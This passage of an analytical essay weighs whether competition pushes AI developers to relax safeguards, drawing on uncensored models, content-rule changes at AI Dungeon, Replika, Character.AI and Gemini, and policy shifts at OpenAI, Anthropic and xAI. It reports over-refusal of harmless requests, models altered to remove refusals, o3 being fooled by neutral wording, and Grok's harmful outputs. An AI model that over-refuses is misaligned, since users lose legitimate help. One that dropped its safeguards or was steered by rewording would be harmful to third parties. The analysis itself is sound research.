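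Criminals use the models too. 10a Labs classified 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous. The malicious category includes hacking, fraud and malicious software, but also any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, so it may include some distasteful but legal content. WYSU describes a cybercrime forum where one member wanted AI to make scam calls and another suggested altering a model. When such users leave, a cautious developer loses customers it was trying to turn away, but the rival still gains whatever money and influence their crimes bring, and other people are harmed.

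Another group objects to companies deciding what is acceptable. The developer of one program for altering models told NPR that a "very small set of entities" makes these decisions, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. These users may dislike being lectured more than being refused. A conservative AI might lose fewer of them if it described its doubts about a plan and left the decision to the user, as it would with predicted votes, though this would still annoy someone who didn't want to be asked.

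Privacy is a common reason for running a model at home, and the participants in Zou's survey were willing to pay to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. But neither privacy nor saving money explains why anyone would choose an uncensored model, since an ordinary open-weight model on the same computer is just as private and costs no more to run. A person might move to a home computer for privacy and then pick an uncensored model because it was the first one on the list. Some of the document-processing programs may have come to use uncensored models this way, since summarising invoices should seldom trigger a refusal.

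### What users give up in quality

The evidence suggests that alteration itself usually reduces a model's quality only slightly. If it reduced quality a lot, the originals' larger download counts would be weak evidence about whether people like caution, because users might want permissiveness but choose the originals for their quality.

Sokhansanj gave 50 prompts, nearly all of them unsafe requests in plain language, to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. About 3% of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense, such as the same sentence repeated over and over, while the unaltered models produced none. Sokhansanj concludes that users do not have to trade ability for permissiveness. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment, which did not measure how well the models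 wrote code or answered ordinary questions.

An independent comparison of the altered Qwen3.5-27B with the original did cover ordinary questions. The altered version scored less than one percentage point lower on a broad exam of academic subjects, a difference that could be due to chance. It scored about six points lower on questions where the popular answer is wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. Users would probably not notice, because the popular answers sound right to most people.

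Makers of altered models describe the quality of their models very differently. The maker of the popular Qwen3.6 version says it keeps all of the original's abilities and refused none of 465 test requests. The maker of the altered Qwen3.5-27B warns that it is a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation" and recommends against using it in commercial products.

Users give up much more by choosing a model small enough to run at home. The most common size among the uncensored models in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a mid-range graphics card. The best open-weight models are far larger. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, for example, has more than 250 billion. In May 2026, WYSU cited an estimate from the International AI Safety Report that open-weight models were less than a year behind the most advanced closed ones. But few people can run the largest open-weight models at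 home, so a typical home model lags further behind ChatGPT than the best open-weight models do.

Paid services can close part of this gap by running larger uncensored models on their own computers. 10a Labs describes one such service, which commissioned a 24-billion-parameter model from the maker of a popular family of uncensored models. The service charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one uncensored text model and $0.50 for another meant for role-play. Its 144 models include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini, so even a company that advertises uncensored AI sells access to the cautious models.

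## Services that tightened their content rules

When a service suddenly tightens its content rules, its existing customers get a more cautious version of a product they already use, usually at the same price. Researchers can then observe what people do, rather than rely on survey answers about what they would do or remember doing. The company also has to decide whether to give in when users object, and its decision is evidence about the premise that developers follow users.

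Nobody knows how many subscribers a service would have lost if it had not tightened its rules. Suppose a service loses 5,000 subscribers in the month before the change and 8,000 in the month after, while a similar service that kept its rules loses 5,000 and then 7,000 over the same two months, perhaps because a holiday ended. Monthly losses rose by 3,000 at the first service, but they rose by 2,000 at the second, so the new rules account for only about 1,000 departures. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two services would otherwise have followed the same trend, and published accounts of tightened rules seldom include such a comparison.

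### AI Dungeon, 2021

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model continues the story from whatever the player types. In early 2021 its maker, Latitude, learned that some players were publishing stories that depicted the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI, then Latitude's only supplier of language models, prohibited such content. Latitude agreed with the prohibition and built its own filter. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, it had to either do so at very short notice or adopt OpenAI's filter, which also blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence.

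The filter raised many false alarms. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player says the filter flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle right after a swear word, and blocked another in which a mother tried to hug her children goodbye before work. The system also automatically banned some players, in some cases for text the model had written.

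Most of these were over-refusals by Latitude's own standards, so they are weak evidence of how many players would have left over a filter that blocked only what the policy prohibited.

Players were also upset at the time because Latitude's staff were reading private stories that the filter had flagged, and because a security researcher had revealed a flaw that exposed players' stories. The researcher estimated that about half of the stories contained adult material. Someone who quit that week could have left because of the filter, the staff's access to private stories or the security flaw, so a count of departures would not show how many people left because of the filter. Privacy may well have mattered most to some players, given what people in Zou's survey would pay for it.

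One commenter claimed afterwards that most people had moved to the rival services NovelAI and HoloAI or to KoboldAI, an open-source program that players can run themselves. The commenter gave no figures and may have overestimated the share, because people who have just moved tend to spend time with others who have moved.

In August 2021 Latitude ended human review and reached a new arrangement with OpenAI. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, a request that triggered OpenAI's filter no longer stopped the game but went to a slower model of Latitude's own. In effect, Latitude was multi-homing for its players, and OpenAI lost only the requests it did not want.

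Latitude later changed its main supplier and stopped depending on any single one. Price or quality may have played a part, but Latitude lists the change among its remedies for the affair. A cautious supplier probably loses more when a business customer leaves than when an individual does, since one decision by Latitude moved the requests of all its players.

AI Dungeon stayed in operation, and by 2023 Latitude was saying that players rarely had trouble with its filters. The company still prohibited the content that had started the dispute.

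### Replika, 2023

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion, which can act as a friend, partner or spouse. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Luka faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. It strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, and companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject".

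*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to classify the tone of 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika in January and February 2023.

| Reddit posts about Replika | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
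| Posts that mention a refund | 3 of 3,072 | 321 of 9,721 |

Positive posts increased too, but many of the apparently joyful ones were jokes, sarcasm or tips for getting round the filter.

This study uses the same period a year earlier as a comparison. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by one point in 2022, so the difference-in-differences is 12 points. After an unrelated Replika update in June 2023, the negative share fell by four points. Neither a seasonal mood nor a general dislike of updates can therefore explain the reaction. De Freitas and colleagues still don't claim that the posts establish a cause.

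It is much harder to estimate from angry posts how many customers Replika lost. The posts came from 3,784 people, and Replika had 2.5 million active users according to the study, so about one user in 660 posted. If each of the 321 refund posts came from a different person who then left, Replika would have lost roughly 0.01% of its users. The posts can't be used to measure the true loss, which could be far larger because most people who cancel a subscription never announce it on Reddit.

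Replika's users were also unusually likely to mind losing erotic role-play. It was a paid feature, and roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* reports that users collected adverts that they said had lured them in with promises of sexual content. People drawn in by an advertised feature will react much more strongly to its removal than people who use an assistant for recipes and spreadsheets.

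Some of the distress was over losing a familiar character. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn. The average was 8 if the companion stayed the same, 51 if it turned cold, and 39 if it turned cold but users could switch back. In another experiment, even an update that only made the companion better at understanding language raised mourning from 14 to 21.

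A conservative AI could have restrictions from the start, so its users would not lose features they already had. The Replika case therefore probably overstates how angry they would be, which matters for the competitiveness objection.

People can also be angry at a company and stay loyal to its product. According to *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary of research at the MIT Media Lab, many people who lose a companion to an update or a safety measure think of the companion as separate from the company that runs it. Someone who feels this way might post angrily about Luka and still pay to talk to the companion.

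On March 24, seven weeks after the change, Luka let people who had joined before February 1 go back to their original companions. *AI Gossip* (2025) describes this as restoring some erotic features for paying users. Luka gave way only to existing customers, who could cancel. The cut-off date would make a good natural experiment if Luka published cancellation rates for people who joined just before and just after it.

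Replika also survived. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) lists it among companion apps with millions of active users, and Sacra's *Character AI* estimates that it has about two million monthly active users and annual revenue of $24 million to $30 million. These numbers are too rough to show whether Replika grew or shrank after the restriction.

### Character.AI, 2024 and 2025

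Character.AI lets people talk to characters that they or other users have created. It prohibits pornography. In June 2024, users complained that the characters had become dull and interchangeable and no longer responded to romantic role-play. In 404 Media's *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’*, the company denied making any "major changes" but said some users might have been included in a test of new features. If so, Character.AI was running a controlled comparison of the kind that outside researchers lack.

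One user told 404 Media that "sometimes I close the app when the filter keeps popping". These are lost sessions, like those in Kireyev's chat logs, but the user may still have kept using the service.

404 Media calls Character.AI one of the strictest services on pornography, while many popular rivals allow erotic role-play. Frustrated users could switch to those rivals or, if they had the technical skill, build their own characters from uncensored models. Yet in 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz ranked Character.AI second to ChatGPT among services based on language models. Although the firm was an investor in Character.AI, its ranking is hard to reconcile with the idea that users reliably leave cautious services for permissive ones, especially in a market where so many users want romance.

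Character.AI announced the larger restriction on October 29, 2025, after several lawsuits over harm to children. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, minors could chat for two hours a day. When the deadline came, some of the heaviest users got a few more weeks of one-hour chats (Jones, *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*). The company also promised a separate version for minors. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the decision, but some doubted that the age checks would work.

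Character.AI is widely said to have fallen from 28 million monthly users to 20 million, but The Decoder's *Character AI keeps young people glued to their smartphones* already gave the lower figure before the ban. The ban looks like a possible cause in Clank's *Character.AI Review 2026* (2026), a blog post that dates the higher figure to mid-2024 and the lower one to January 2026.

| Date | Active users | Where the figure appears |
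|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | About 20 million | An investor's post quoted by 404 Media |
| Mid-2024 | 28 million | Clank |
| December 2024 | 28 million | De Freitas and colleagues |
| Before the ban | 20 million | The Decoder |
| January 2026 | 20 million | Clank |

Any fall to 20 million therefore happened before the ban. There may have been no fall, since one estimate was already 20 million at the time of the supposed peak, and different ways of counting can easily give results this far apart. The January 2026 figure may repeat the older one, in which case it is not evidence of the ban's effect.

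Slightly better evidence exists about the earlier safeguards, which included filtered characters, limits on romantic conversations and a tool for parents. Dataconomy's *Character AI is closing the door on under 18 users* (2025) reports a noticeable decline in use by minors after these measures. Some minors may have left for less restricted services, but others may have stayed and claimed to be adults, which would also lower the count of minors.

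With the ban, Character.AI turned away some very devoted customers, though its chief executive said the decision "wasn't a very hard" one. Jones quotes figures from the traffic-tracking firm Similarweb showing that Character.AI's users visited 26 times a month for about 18 minutes each time, compared with 13 visits of about six minutes for ChatGPT. Character.AI's users therefore spent about six times as long on the site each month. Similarweb doesn't count minors separately, but Character.AI's audience was much younger than ChatGPT's. The ban doesn't show whether young users would have put up with more caution, because Character.AI didn't give them the choice.

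### Gemini, 2026

The evidence is weakest for the most recent case, the Gemini app. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, says that an update around August 26 made the app block harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. It says the app's Google Play rating then fell from 4.66 stars to 3.86. The post is dated September 8 but cites a complaint that it dates to September 9 in one place and August 9 in another.

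The lower rating of 3.86 must cover only recent reviews or give them much more weight. In July, AppGoblin's *Google Gemini* listed 40.7 million ratings, with an average of 4.57 and about 646,000 new ones a week. Pulling the average of all ratings down to 3.86 would take about 10 million new one-star ratings, which would need almost 16 weeks even if every new rating gave one star.

Recent reviews can swing sharply for reasons unrelated to filters. *Market intelligence*, from MWM, the blog's source for the August fall, reported a drop from 3.66 to 2.87 stars after an update in June, when reviewers were complaining about bugs and invented facts. On Apple's American store, the average was still 4.7 after an update in late September, according to AppFollow's *Google Gemini*. But that average covers nearly 2.3 million ratings, so a few bad weeks would hardly have moved it.

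First-hand complaints are easy to find, but many predate the August update and concern AI Studio, Google's site for developers. In the forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, users describe finished responses vanishing from the screen. One user's requests failed in Persian but went through in English. Another says a question was blocked until they replaced the digit "2" with the word "second". By the summer, one participant found the filters milder than two months earlier. In May 2025, Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support* reported that a Gemini update had disabled the filter settings that apps for trauma survivors relied on. Because the filters changed so often, there is no stable period before the August update to compare with the period after it.

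Google has given little explanation. In the release notes for the August version, it mentioned only "the latest advances from our models", according to the blog. In the forum thread, a Google employee said that a problem with error messages "should be cleaned up now". Users replied that they had been asking about the filters.

Two participants in the forum reacted differently. One planned to start paying for Grok, "even though it is not as good as Gemini", which is what the market argument predicts. Another hinted at having moved to Claude Opus, made by Anthropic, a company with a reputation for caution. This writer complained that Gemini had also become worse at following instructions and keeping track of a plot, so the quality of the fiction seems to have mattered at least as much as the filters.

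Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Gemini's monthly users rose from 950 million in July to more than a billion by October 28. That total shows no loss, but even if 1% of the July users had left over the filters, which would be 9.5 million people and several times Replika's entire user base, growth elsewhere would have hidden it.

Growth may have slowed. Gemini added an average of about 100 million monthly users a quarter in the first half of 2026, then about 50 million in the next quarter. However, Google publishes round minimums such as "1B+", so the real slowdown could be smaller. Google also removed two of the three models from free accounts on October 9, which could have put off far more people than the filter on fiction did.

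### Which restrictions lasted

All four services survived, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that a service can tighten its rules and survive. Researchers and journalists write about apps with millions of users, and a small app that collapsed after tightening its filter might leave only a few angry posts.

The first three companies tightened their rules under outside pressure, from a supplier, a regulator and lawsuits. Their later decisions depended on what the pressure was about. Latitude kept its ban on stories that sexualise children but relaxed the filtering that went beyond it. Luka had responded to a complaint about minors by removing a feature for adults too, then restored it for many of those adults. Character.AI aimed its restriction at minors and went ahead despite their protests.

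Users therefore won back much of what they had lost when the company had restricted more than it needed to. They had much less success against the core of a restriction that an outside party was prepared to enforce. No regulator or supplier currently requires an AI to abstain from novel plans, so the developer of a conservative AI that did so would often have to resist user complaints alone.

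## How developers have loosened and tightened their policies

The largest developers revise their rules at least once a year and usually publish reasons, so their documents can be used to check the second premise of the market argument, that developers become less cautious to keep users. From early 2025 to late 2026, developers both loosened and tightened their rules, and they hardly ever gave competition as the reason. This doesn't settle whether competition influenced them, since a company has little to gain from announcing that it relaxed a safeguard to protect its revenue.

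### Better filters and lower bars

A developer can reduce refusals by using a filter that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or by answering requests that it used to consider too risky. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and an assistant's filter blocks 18 of them along with 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Either change can reduce those 98 false alarms.

| Filter | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests blocked | All refusals |
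|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 18 | 2 | 98 | 116 |
| Better filter | 18 | 2 | 10 | 28 |
| Lowered bar | 8 | 12 | 10 | 18 |

In both cases, the share of harmless requests that the assistant refuses falls from 10% to about 1%, so ordinary users see the same improvement. But lowering the bar also lets through six times as many harmful requests as before. Someone who counts only refusals would see a drop from 116 to 28 or 18, and could not tell whether the developer had become less cautious.

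A better filter removes a reason for users to leave and doesn't reduce safety, so it weakens the competitiveness objection. Similarly, the city's AI could stop asking officials about merged licensing departments and be no less conservative, as long as it still asked about predicted votes.

Filters can still improve. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found that when open models reason about safety before answering, the reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision to refuse. They trained a small model to explore the harmful reading of a request and then give a safe answer. The model balanced safety and over-refusal better than other open models of its size and type, and about as well as an earlier model more than four times as large. *ALTSTEER* (2026) makes refusals more useful by adding explanations and safer alternatives, without changing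 which requests are refused.

### How OpenAI replaced refusals

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the best-documented change, which OpenAI made with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had trained earlier models to judge the user's intent and then either answer in full or refuse, which made them easy to fool. Its model o3 gave complete specifications when a user asked in neutral technical language how to ignite a firework composition from a distance, but refused when the user worded the request slightly more suspiciously.

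OpenAI trained GPT-5 to produce "safe completions" instead, which means that the training judges the answer rather than the request. Each answer receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is

r = h × s.

For example, a complete answer to a dangerous question might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details and suggests a safer alternative might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as much as the policy allows.

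Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3, and two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT's traffic. In the smaller models, safe completions improved safety on prompts that could serve either good or bad ends and left it about the same on others. Human reviewers judged 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% of the old version's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of cases and the old one in 30%.

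OpenAI also loosened its policy, so a better filter may not fully explain these results. Its earlier policy on wrongdoing ruled out anything close to advice or instructions. Under the new policy, an answer is unacceptable if it would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work. A grader that applies the new policy will count as safe some answers that the old policy prohibited, which favours a model trained on the new policy.

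Two of the checks avoid this problem because the raters were not given OpenAI's policy. One used human reviewers, and the other used an automatic grader to rate how much harm the unsafe answers could do. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

The new version was slightly less safe in one case, openly malicious prompts about illegal activity in the comparison of smaller models. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. Although OpenAI was testing its own product, the evidence suggests that most of the change came from a more accurate filter and a smaller part from looser rules on general information about crime.

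### Refusal rates measured from outside

Outside researchers have checked some of these changes. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia passages on 421 topics, such as gun policy and religion. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic.

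This confirms OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less often. But nearly all encyclopedia passages are harmless, so the method measures over-refusal and can't show whether GPT-5 also answers more harmful requests. In the filter example, it would detect the fall in blocked harmless requests from 98 to 10, but not whether the filter still blocked 18 harmful requests or only eight.

The same monitoring found increases in refusals that no company had announced. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing text about abortion medication, around the time that Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail it. Dai and colleagues suggest that these events might be connected but don't show that they are. Published policies evidently leave out some changes in how assistants behave, including some that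 make them stricter.

Anthropic reported in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. Meta reported in April 2025 that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Meta also compared Llama 4's political lean with Grok's, one of the few times a developer has mentioned a rival when announcing such a change.

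### Changes in both directions

The table lists the main changes and the reasons developers gave for them. Many entries come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a dated log that includes revisions to the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

| Date | Change | Direction | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI opens the Model Spec to more controversial topics | Looser | Intellectual freedom, outside feedback |
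| April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 refuses fewer political questions | Looser | Reducing political bias |
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds filters against help with biological weapons | Tighter | A more capable model |
| August 2025 | OpenAI introduces safe completions | More accurate, slightly looser | Better technology |
| September 2025 | Anthropic adds rules on hacking and AI agents | Tighter | New capabilities, user feedback, regulation |
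| October 2025 | OpenAI expands its guidance on delusions and emotional reliance | Tighter | Users' well-being |
| December 2025 | OpenAI adds principles for users under 18 | Tighter | Teenagers' needs |
| January 2026 | X and xAI restrict Grok's edits to images of real people | Tighter | Misuse, law |
| March 2026 | OpenAI reduces "unnecessary dead ends" in ChatGPT | Looser or more accurate | User feedback |
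| August 2026 | OpenAI adds special access for approved security workers | Looser for those approved | Defensive work |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's rewritten usage policy takes effect | Both | New capabilities, observed misuse, customer feedback |

The March 2026 entry is the clearest case of a developer following its users. OpenAI wrote that the update to GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback". Removing an unnecessary dead end sounds more like correcting an over-refusal than relaxing a standard, though OpenAI published no test that would distinguish the two. In January 2026, OpenAI also reduced the time ChatGPT spends thinking before it answers, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses.

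OpenAI can tighten its policies quickly in response to its own monitoring. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated tools had detected more potentially problematic content.

Politics may have contributed to the February 2025 revision. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing significant harm, though the company kept the ban on detailed instructions for building a bomb. OpenAI attributed the revision to feedback and research. Dai and colleagues point out that it came shortly after a change of US president. That timing is consistent with a political motive but doesn't prove one, and the Trump administration didn't announce until July, five months after the revision, that the federal government would only buy models that were "ideologically neutral".

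Anthropic's latest policy loosens some restrictions in ways that better technology doesn't explain. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared it with the previous version and found that Anthropic had dropped a rule against using personal data to target voters. Anthropic also no longer treats automatically generated news as a high-risk use, a classification that had required human review and a notice that AI was involved. Both changes mostly benefit organisations that produce political or editorial content.

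The same policy is stricter in other ways. Anthropic used to reserve the right to suspend customers if it learned they had broken the rules, and can now do so if it suspects they have. It also added requirements for hardware that Claude controls. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that a new section on deceptive campaigns mainly gathers existing rules into one place. Anthropic wrote the section after finding that propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts.

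### ChatGPT's adult mode and Grok's permissive modes

If losing users to permissive rivals were enough to make a developer loosen its rules, it would likely loosen them on sexual content. Role-play traffic on open models suggests that demand for such content is high, and Grok, a large rival, already offers it. TechSpot notes that Grok is well known for its Spicy mode and looser guardrails.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. He argued that restrictions introduced to protect people with mental health problems had made the assistant less enjoyable for many others, and that new tools made it safe to relax the restrictions. When people objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

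OpenAI missed its original December date for ChatGPT's adult mode and then postponed the launch again, saying it had more important upgrades to work on, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* reports. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition inside and around the company. OpenAI said it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and the old restrictions remained.

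This is a fairly good counterexample to the second premise, because OpenAI knew that some users wanted the feature and that a rival would serve them. Investors were among those who objected, although one might expect them to want the extra revenue. But OpenAI may also have concluded that adult mode would bring in little money compared with its other products. If so, its decision is better evidence of the size of the demand than of OpenAI's willingness to resist it.

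xAI has moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI and had to retreat twice. In July 2025 it told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and removed the instruction within days after Grok praised Hitler. In January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, X first limited image generation to paying subscribers. It then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Regulators in several countries had opened investigations by then.

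Most of the people in those images were not the customers who had made them, so the episode fits the theory that outsiders enforce caution. It also shows that a permissive developer may have to give up part of what distinguishes it from its rivals.

### Checking who is asking

Better text filters can't solve every case, since a security worker and a criminal may type the same request. A developer can judge such requests better if it knows who is asking.

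Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted this approach. Anthropic introduced stricter filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) tightened the company's rules on hacking. Rijo reports that the new policy names two programmes through which customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two levels of access for approved defenders doing security work that a system's owner has explicitly authorised.

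Verification lets a developer relax a rule for people with a good reason while keeping it for everyone else. It could bring back some of the security researchers who now use uncensored models. But they have to apply and wait for approval, which they don't need for an uncensored model. The developer can also misjudge whom to trust.

Age checks use the same principle to restrict people. In a 2024 policy post, Anthropic wrote that its consumer terms prohibited use by anyone under 18, but it allowed other organisations to build products for minors with Claude if they added safeguards. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* described checks by selfie or identity document. The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had just made Claude unavailable to minors. Since the rule already existed, the change was probably in enforcement or public attention.

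Anthropic runs a separate check of government identity documents to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. An Anthropic engineer told a dissatisfied user that the check affected only a small subset of people, according to Gizmodo. Users complain about such checks, but one who threatened to cancel and switch to an open model admitted to barely using Claude any more.

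OpenAI allows teenage users but gives them a more restricted assistant. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that since August 2026 OpenAI has applied this version to every user it detects as under 18. The assistant avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. However, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that the teenage version's safeguards did not work as promised when Common Sense Media tested them.

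### Lawsuits and regulators

OpenAI launched the version for teenagers while facing many lawsuits, and Jucan (2026) connects the two in *OpenAI anunță schimbări pentru ChatGPT, după valul de procese intentate în SUA*. Florida had sued the company in June. Eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14, two months after the launch, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

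The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Private plaintiffs have filed more than a dozen suits alleging similar harms. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

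These cases give developers a financial reason to tighten rules on self-harm and minors, even if most users would prefer looser ones. A customer who cancels over a refusal costs the developer perhaps $20 a month, while a single verdict for a family whose child was harmed by an answer could exceed the revenue from thousands of subscribers.

Developers also face regulatory pressure from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has warned that the inquiry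 could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

The FTC is using its authority over unfair or deceptive practices, so much may depend on whether a company's product matches its promises. That could hurt cautious developers in one respect, because a developer that advertises strong safeguards and falls short may be easier to accuse of deception than one that promised very little. The investigation evidently includes Anthropic, despite its reputation for caution.

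Neither the lawsuits nor the inquiry would do much for conservatism about novel actions, since they concern recognisable harms to particular people.

### Clauses tied to rivals' conduct

Developers' policies on catastrophic risks show the most direct signs of competitive pressure. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

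Anthropic included a similar exception in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use whichever capable model provides it. If such a model is already available, a second developer's safeguards prevent little additional harm, but they still cause false alarms, use computing power and drive away customers.

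But if five developers all have a clause like this, the least cautious of them can release the other four from their commitments. OpenAI promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's even after an adjustment, which limits how far it could lower them at once. It might still lower them again if the rival relaxed its own further. A conditional commitment can also encourage caution if it leads rivals to adopt the same measures together, which seems to be what Google DeepMind intended.

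These clauses permit a developer to lower its safeguards but don't show that it has done so. Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, went further in February 2026 and narrowed the conditions under which it would hold back a dangerous model. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, cited competition as a reason, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

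This supports a somewhat different premise from the market argument's. Anthropic was responding to what other developers were building, and would have faced the same problem even if no user had left over a refusal. A developer can give in to this kind of pressure while its market share is growing, as Anthropic's was in early 2026.

These clauses are also harder to justify for a conservative AI. A biological weapon can harm people everywhere, whichever model helped make it, so one developer's restraint achieves little if a rival shows none. But if one city's AI replaces elections with predicted votes, a neighbouring city still has its elections as long as its own AI does not do the same.

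## Choices made by companies and governments

Large buyers can put more pressure on a developer than consumers can. A consumer who dislikes one of Claude's rules can only cancel a subscription, but a government department can also demand that Anthropic drop the rule and tell its own suppliers to stop using Claude. Large buyers may also matter more than consumers for the most capable systems. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it offered the model for defensive cybersecurity work and gave several government agencies access.

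### What businesses pay for

According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), businesses spend $177 billion a year deploying AI, more than four times the whole market a year earlier. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and gains if the market looks large.

Ramp, which sells expense management software, publishes a monthly index of the AI services its customers pay for. The index draws attention to Ramp's products, and Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms. But the index records actual payments and, according to *AI adoption in 2026* by the investor Benaich (2026), covers more than 85,000 businesses. The December and January figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, the April figures from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), and the August figures from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

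| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| August 2026 | 43.8% | 39.8% |

The developer with the stronger reputation for caution went from less than half its rival's share to a small lead in eight months.

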